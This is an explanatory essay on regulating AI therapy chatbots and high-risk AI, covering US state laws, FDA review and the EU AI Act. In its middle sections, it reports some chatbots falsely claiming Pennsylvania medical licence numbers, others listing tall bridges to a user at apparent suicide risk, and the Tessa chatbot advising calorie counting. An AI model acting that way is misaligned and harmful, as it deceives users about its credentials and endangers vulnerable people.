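Utah permits mental health chatbots. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), the chatbot must disclose that it is AI before first use, at the start of a conversation if the user has been away for seven days, and whenever a user asks. The supplier may not sell what users write or use it to target advertising. The law covers any conversational AI that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition, so it could apply to a general chatbot.

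| | Illinois | Nevada | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot sold as a therapist | Prohibited | Prohibited | Allowed, with disclosure and privacy rules |
| General chatbot that people use for therapy | Unclear | Allowed, unless the provider presents it as a therapist | Same rules, if a reasonable person would think it offers therapy |
| Therapist has AI draft a treatment plan | Apparently allowed, with review and approval | Apparently prohibited | Not addressed |
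| Highest fine per violation | $10,000 | $15,000 | $2,500 |

Utah's safety rules are mostly voluntary. A supplier that files a safety policy with the state and follows it gains a defence against claims of unlicensed or unprofessional practice. The policy must describe how licensed therapists take part in development, how the company responds to acute danger, and how it tests that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. The state doesn't have to check whether a product meets this demanding standard before accepting the policy. A supplier that files nothing forgoes only the defence and must still follow the rules on disclosure, data and advertising.

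The standard also compares the chatbot only with a human therapist, so a chatbot that doesn't meet the standard could still help someone who can't get therapy.

### Imitators, a veto and a lawsuit

Most of the other states with such bans followed Illinois. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, but their laws are quite different. Rhode Island copied the Illinois structure almost word for word in June 2026, while Tennessee only forbids advertising or representing an AI system as a qualified mental health professional (Moen, 2026, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*). Tennessee's law lets individuals sue, which the Illinois and Nevada laws don't provide for.

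Moen also counts twelve laws in eleven states on "companion" chatbots, which people use for company or friendship. These laws require a notice that the user is talking to AI and a protocol for referring people with suicidal thoughts to crisis services. They may protect the second person in the Chicago example better than a ban on AI therapy, because they apply whether or not the product is called therapy.

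California's legislature passed its own bill, SB 903, by 40 votes to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Ibarra (2026) reports in *As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice* that the bill's author, Steve Padilla, wanted to let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. He found its restrictions too broad, including a requirement that professionals directly approve routine screening results, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). He signed another bill, AB 1979, which bars AI from independently performing functions reserved to licensed clinicians in health facilities.

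According to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026), President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but Illinois and other states kept doing so.

In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters, over chatbots that posed as licensed professionals. The news organisation Spotlight PA then tried chatbots on other sites, and those on five of them gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when asked (White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*). It is much easier to prove that a licence number is false than that therapy is bad. In some cases the reporter had to describe a doctor character first, so not every company had set out to offer a chatbot doctor.

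### The evidence for a ban

Jared Moore and colleagues tested how models respond to people with mental illness in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025). In one experiment, models read short descriptions of people and answered questions such as whether they would work closely with the person described. The answers showed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression. A client who encounters such stigma may stop seeking help.

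In another experiment, the researchers sent messages that called for a careful reply. In one, the user had just lost a job and asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres, and some chatbots listed bridges. Licensed therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, while commercial therapy chatbots did so less than 60% of the time.

Those models are now old, and a handful of short messages can't show how a whole course of therapy would go. Newer models missed few emergencies in the psychiatric triage study, though the messages in that study were much plainer than the question about bridges. Moore and colleagues also argue that a therapeutic relationship needs a human with an identity and something at stake. If they are right, the objection would still apply to models that made fewer errors.

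The chatbot Tessa shows how a tested product can become unsafe. In 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, was closing its helpline and planned to direct people to Tessa. The charity withdrew it at the end of May after users reported that it recommended counting calories and losing weight, which can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Tessa originally gave scripted replies, and a randomised trial of about 700 women found that this version reduced their worries about weight and shape. The company that ran Tessa later added generative AI, so the trial hadn't tested the version people were using. The charity said it hadn't known about the change.

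The Illinois Act might not have stopped Tessa, since the charity could have called it a self-help programme.

### The evidence against a ban

The best evidence that a chatbot can treat people comes from a trial of Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built for therapy. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Michael Heinz and colleagues recruited 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

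After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 without it, and after eight weeks by 7.9 and 4.2. The effects were 0.85 to 0.90 standard deviations for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating disorders. Researchers commonly call 0.8 a large effect. Participants used Therabot for more than six hours on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients tend to rate theirs with a human therapist.

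Staff monitored the participants' conversations with Therabot, though, and contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies from the chatbot. That is about one intervention for every four people in the treatment group. At the same rate, a product with a million users would need roughly 260,000 interventions. The trial supports using Therabot with staff supervision, but doesn't show what would happen without it. The Illinois Act would forbid a clinic from offering even the supervised version, because the chatbot talks to clients.

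Outperforming a waiting list is weak evidence that a chatbot can match a therapist. Liana Spytska (2025) compared a chatbot called Friend with human therapy for 104 women with anxiety disorders in Ukrainian war zones. Anxiety fell by 45% to 50% with a therapist and by 30% to 35% with the chatbot, depending on the scale used. The therapists saw their clients three times a week, more often than most patients could expect. The study had no untreated group, so some of the improvement in both groups may have happened without treatment.

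For people who can't get a therapist, AI therapy can realistically be compared with a waiting list. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots* acknowledges that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada's law could deny residents a safe and effective new treatment. Nevada's social workers supported the ban, citing risks to the public and to "the integrity of licensed professionals" (NASW-NV's *AI regulation in Nevada*). They have a financial interest in keeping out a cheap competitor, but they may still be right about the risk.

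Many people who would once have waited for a therapist now talk to a general chatbot. A ban on specialised therapy chatbots may send people to general ones, so a trial comparing the two would be especially useful to legislators.

### Approving one product at a time

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. It assesses each product for the medical use its maker claims. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes digital mental health devices as products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. A company would need evidence to claim that its chatbot treats depression, a claim that a company selling a general assistant does not make.

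The committee of outside experts met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health. Its chair said the meeting would not focus on widely available AI tools, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Members saw promise in the technology, but ICT&health's *FDA assesses AI-driven digital mental health devices* (2025) reports that they worried about people's susceptibility to what AI tells them, the difficulty of monitoring suicidal thoughts, and the effects of long-term use. A four-week trial like Therabot's can show little about long-term effects.

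Ten months later the FDA had still not authorised a generative AI product for a mental health condition. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026) reports that there were none among the 1,614 authorisations on the agency's list of AI devices. The FDA had cleared narrower software, including Motivista, a non-conversational prescription product for some symptoms of schizophrenia.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on all medical devices that use generative AI, asking how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). Moen overlooks this broader step in writing that nothing public followed the meeting. The paper drew hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Some lawyers doubt that the agency has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job (Law360, *FDA 'Competency' Take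 On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*).

The FDA may not always require proof of safety before medical AI reaches patients. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes a policy of allowing that proof to come later. For therapy chatbots, such a policy would remove much of the advantage of product approval unless someone monitored users as closely as the Therabot staff did.

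### Banning the role or testing the product

A ban is quick and doesn't require measuring how well chatbots perform. Illinois could act without deciding which of dozens of apps were safe. But a ban treats a product with excellent trial results the same as one that nobody has tested. The Illinois Act has no exemption for research, supervised chatbots or products that the FDA has authorised, so the legislature would have to amend it to allow a good product.

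Product approval can respond to evidence, but it takes time and money, and it has to cover the version people use. If a regulator had cleared Tessa as a scripted program and then allowed the company to add generative AI without another test, the approval process would have failed as much as the design did. Language models change often, so a regulator would have to decide which updates need a new trial.

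In August 2025, there was little evidence to support unsupervised chatbots sold as therapists, so banning them was a defensible precaution. Keeping the ban on a product that succeeds in trials is harder to defend, at least when its users would otherwise get no treatment. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903* (2026) describes an April 2026 version of the state's bill that exempted tools consistent with FDA guidance. A state could similarly ban AI therapy by default but exempt products that the FDA has authorised. General chatbots could still escape both the ban and FDA review, because their developers neither sell them as therapy nor seek FDA authorisation to provide it.

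## The EU AI Act and the idea of intended purpose

The European Union's AI Act, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), covers AI in most of the economy, whereas Illinois banned it from one role. The Act classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose. The same language model can be almost unregulated when used to draft a newsletter but subject to many requirements when used to rank job applicants. This approach suits products with one function but is much harder to apply to a general chatbot.

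### Sorting systems by use

The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act prohibits nine practices, including social scoring and inferring people's emotions at work or school. High-risk uses are legal if the companies involved meet certain duties. Some other systems only have to be transparent, so a chatbot must normally let people know they are talking to AI. The Act sets no rules for most remaining uses, though developers of general-purpose models have separate duties concerning the model itself.

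Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. Or it can have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. An unlisted use in one of these areas is not high-risk under Annex III, however much harm it could do.

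A provider can exempt a listed system that doesn't profile people and does only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that writes job descriptions. If a recruiter supplies the tasks and qualifications and the software only writes the text, it is exempt. If the software also sets the qualifications, it is high-risk, because those affect who can get the job.

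Adding a human reviewer doesn't exempt a system from the high-risk rules. The Commission treats human oversight as one of the duties that come with a high-risk use. Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, by contrast, human review makes many such uses permissible.

The Act would classify some of the uses discussed so far as follows:

| Use | Category |
|---|---|
| Inferring employees' emotions from their voices | Prohibited, except for medical or safety reasons |
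| Inferring shoppers' emotions from their faces | High-risk |
| Ranking job applicants | High-risk |
| Helping a judge research the law for a case | High-risk |
| Helping a lawyer write a brief | Not high-risk |
| Offering a self-help therapy chatbot | Not on the Annex III list |
| Selecting targets for a purely military weapon | Outside the Act |

### Prohibitions based on rights and on doubt

Most of the prohibitions would make sense even if the technology worked perfectly. According to the recitals, the numbered explanations before the Act's articles, the Act bans social scoring because it can violate people's dignity and exclude whole groups. It bans predicting crimes from a person's profile alone because people should be judged on what they have actually done. A more accurate predictor would still judge them on their profiles. In the threshold rule, these reasons concern $K$, the loss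 people bear even when the system is right.

The Act prohibits emotion recognition in the workplace partly because of doubt that it works. Recital 44 cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of systems that infer emotions, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person does so inconsistently. It lists limited reliability among the systems' main shortcomings, and adds that they are intrusive, can discriminate, and are especially risky where one side has power over the other, as employers do over workers.

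The Act allows a shop to read its customers' faces as a high-risk use, though the technology is just as unreliable there, so unreliability alone can't explain the prohibition. The imbalance of power explains the difference, because a customer can leave far more easily than an employee can. The exception for medical and safety reasons is harder to reconcile with the doubt about the science, since a system that misreads emotions is no more accurate in a clinic. Defenders of the exception could argue that a larger benefit justifies accepting more errors. Illinois made no such exception, even for licensed therapists.

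If emotion recognition became reliable, the scientific objection to it would disappear, but the objection about power would remain. Even then, the Commission couldn't lift the prohibition by itself. It can amend the list of high-risk uses under certain conditions, but changing a prohibition takes new legislation, as the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) explains. The prohibitions are therefore the hardest part of the Act to update, and this one relies partly on a judgement about the technology of 2024.

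Recital 44 concerns emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or voice. The prohibition therefore also seems not to cover a language model that guesses employees' moods from their written messages, even if its guesses are no better than those based on biometric data.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends for it, as described in the provider's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documents. The provider is the person or organization that develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is a use outside the intended purpose that people can be expected to try.

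Suppose a provider sells software for scoring applicants for warehouse jobs. It can foresee that some customers will also use the software for management jobs, where it may do badly. The provider has to consider that risk and warn about it in the instructions, but it doesn't have to make the software good at choosing managers.

This division of responsibility works when a product has a clear purpose. A general chatbot has no single purpose, so a developer that describes it only as a helpful assistant could be said to intend every use or none in particular. In its draft guidelines, the Commission leans towards the first interpretation. It treats a system as high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable.

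The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says this effectively creates a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and may set a demanding standard for developers. Many developers advertise their products for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions.

The Commission's approach sensibly aims to stop companies from avoiding the high-risk duties by describing their products vaguely. But it is hard to reconcile with the Act's definitions, under which a foreseeable use that the provider never described looks like misuse. Under the draft guidelines, such a use is part of the intended purpose unless the provider has ruled it out. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

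### An employer ranks applicants with a chatbot

A logistics firm in Rotterdam might receive 300 applications for a dispatcher job, have a general chatbot rank them, and have a recruiter interview the top ten. This would be a high-risk use under Annex III. According to the draft guidelines, the system only has to appreciably influence the hiring decision, so the use is high-risk even if the recruiter is free to ignore the ranking.

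The developer's description of the chatbot determines whether the developer or the firm has to meet the provider's duties. If the developer promoted the chatbot for recruitment, or presented it as suitable for everything, it was already a high-risk system, so the developer is the provider and the firm is only the deployer.

If the developer clearly and consistently excluded high-risk uses, the firm has changed the system's intended purpose by using it for one. Under *Article 25* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), it then becomes the provider of a high-risk system, although it has never trained a model. It would also become the provider if it put its own name on an existing high-risk system or substantially modified one.

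The firm's duties would include:

- **Instructions for use (Article 13).** The firm must document what the system is for, how accurate it is, what could make it fail and how to interpret its output. Its own recruiters may be the only readers, but writing the instructions would force the firm to find out.
- **Human oversight (Article 14).** The recruiters must be able to understand the system's limits, override its ranking and stop it. The Act specifically mentions automation bias as something they should remain aware of. Whether such oversight works in practice is as uncertain here as it is for Anthropic's review requirement.
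- **Accuracy (Article 15).** The system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its life. The Act sets no minimum figure.
- **Use (Article 26).** Because the firm is also the deployer, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using the system.

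As the provider, the firm also needs a risk management system, technical documentation and a formal assessment that the AI system complies with the Act. For most duties that apply to high-risk systems, a breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

Accuracy would be the hardest of these to check, because nobody knows for certain which applicant would make the best dispatcher. The firm could ask experienced recruiters to rank a sample of the applications independently, then compare their rankings with the model's. It could also run the same 300 applications through the model twice, then a third time with the names changed. If one of the top ten changes between the identical runs but four change when the names do, the names are probably affecting who gets an interview. The firm would need to repeat the test several times to be confident, and again after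 the developer updates the model.

### What a developer gains by excluding high-risk uses

A developer that successfully excludes high-risk uses is not the provider of the Rotterdam firm's system, and it avoids some of the work of helping the firm comply. Under Article 25, the original provider normally has to give the new provider information, reasonable technical access and other assistance. But if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, it doesn't have to hand over the documentation.

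The Act also requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give some documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems. Even so, the firm would have most of the duties, despite knowing less about the model than the developer does. That is partly fair, since the firm chose the use and knows the job it is filling. But it can't examine the training data, and it may not learn that the model has changed until the rankings change.

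A provider cannot exclude high-risk uses with just a sentence in its terms of service. The Commission says the limits must be clear and coherent across all the provider's materials, and that an exclusion fails if the examples or marketing effectively promote the excluded use. An advertisement that shows a recruiter using the model to sort CVs could therefore undo an exclusion of recruitment uses.

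OpenAI's and Anthropic's public usage policies don't contain such an exclusion, because both allow customers to use AI in employment decisions if a human reviews the result. Since human review doesn't change a system's classification, these policies alone would not keep ChatGPT or Claude out of the high-risk category under the draft. To benefit from an exclusion, a developer would have to stop promoting its general product to HR departments and would lose sales as a result. It could still sell them a separate recruitment product and accept the provider's duties for that product.

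Exclusions could also turn many small employers into providers without their knowing it. A recruiter who pastes 12 CVs into a chatbot is unlikely to think of this as changing the system's intended purpose, and it isn't certain that it legally counts as a change. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

None of the high-risk duties above applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. In force since 27 July 2026, it set these dates:

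| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The first eight prohibitions have applied since February 2025. The Omnibus added the ninth, which applies from 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Rotterdam firm may not use AI to read applicants' emotions from a video interview, but for now it can use AI to rank their CVs without meeting the Act's high-risk duties. Data protection and discrimination law still apply.

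Legislators postponed the duties because the technical standards and national authorities needed to apply them were late. A standard could turn a phrase such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into specific tests, and a company that follows an officially published standard is presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, says that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended deadline in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

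The guidelines on classification are unfinished too. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. According to Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of the year.

Some systems will stay exempt even after December 2027. A company that lawfully put a type of system on the market before the cut-off date can keep selling that type without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. For products built on language models, how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. If it doesn't, a recruitment tool could stay exempt while behaving quite differently from the version sold before the cut-off.

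### Whether a list of uses can keep up

The most common objection to Annex III is that legislators can't foresee every dangerous use. Therapy chatbots are an example. In its first yearly review, published in May 2026, the Commission decided to monitor self-help therapy chatbots and collect more evidence rather than add them to the list. Smith (2026), in *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, objects that such products have caused documented deaths in Europe and still fall entirely outside the high-risk rules. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression could be high-risk as a medical device, but calling it self-help may avoid that, much as relabeling a product may help a company in Illinois.

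The Commission can add a use without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas and only if the use is at least as risky as those already listed. Health is not one of the eight areas, so it isn't clear that therapy chatbots would qualify. The Commission doesn't have to review the areas themselves until August 2028.

The EU can act faster when legislators agree. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that the same review identified a possible gap concerning AI-generated sexual images. The Omnibus banned the systems involved two months later. With a list, companies also know in advance which uses are covered, whereas under a general rule against "dangerous uses" they would have to guess.

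A list of uses also goes out of date more slowly than a list of models or error rates would, because losing a job opportunity matters to an applicant whichever model ranked the candidates. To deal with one likely change, the draft guidelines treat agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose as a single system. A company therefore can't escape the duties by splitting the ranking into small steps.

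### Costs and self-assessment

Companies also object to the cost of compliance, and the EU has partly agreed. The Omnibus says the missing standards and authorities made the burden "heavier than expected". It also extends the simplified documentation for small and medium-sized companies to firms with up to about 750 employees.

The cost of compliance depends heavily on who has to comply. Suppose, using invented figures, that testing and documenting a ranking system costs €50,000. A firm with 500 applicants a year that does this itself pays €100 per applicant in the first year. A specialist provider with 1,000 customers could spread the same cost across them at €50 each, though each customer would still have its own duties as a deployer. Under the Act, a difference like this would probably push smaller employers towards specialised products. That would be an improvement if those products are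 better tested than a general chatbot, but a loss if the extra price mainly pays for paperwork.

The objection to self-assessment seems stronger. Providers decide whether their systems are high-risk, and they also certify their own compliance for all uses in Annex III except some biometric systems, which outside bodies currently assess. A provider saves a great deal of money by judging its product exempt, so it has an incentive to describe an influential ranking as a minor preparatory task.

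Defenders can reply that outside assessment of every system would be slow and expensive, and that providers' own assessments are open to review. A provider that claims an exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum, several countries had not yet appointed some of those authorities in the summer of 2026.

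Self-certification works better for lawyers' court filings, because an opponent has a strong incentive to check them. A rejected applicant in Rotterdam would know that the firm used AI, but would not see the other 299 applications or the firm's accuracy tests. Probably nobody outside the firm will check those tests unless an authority asks for them.
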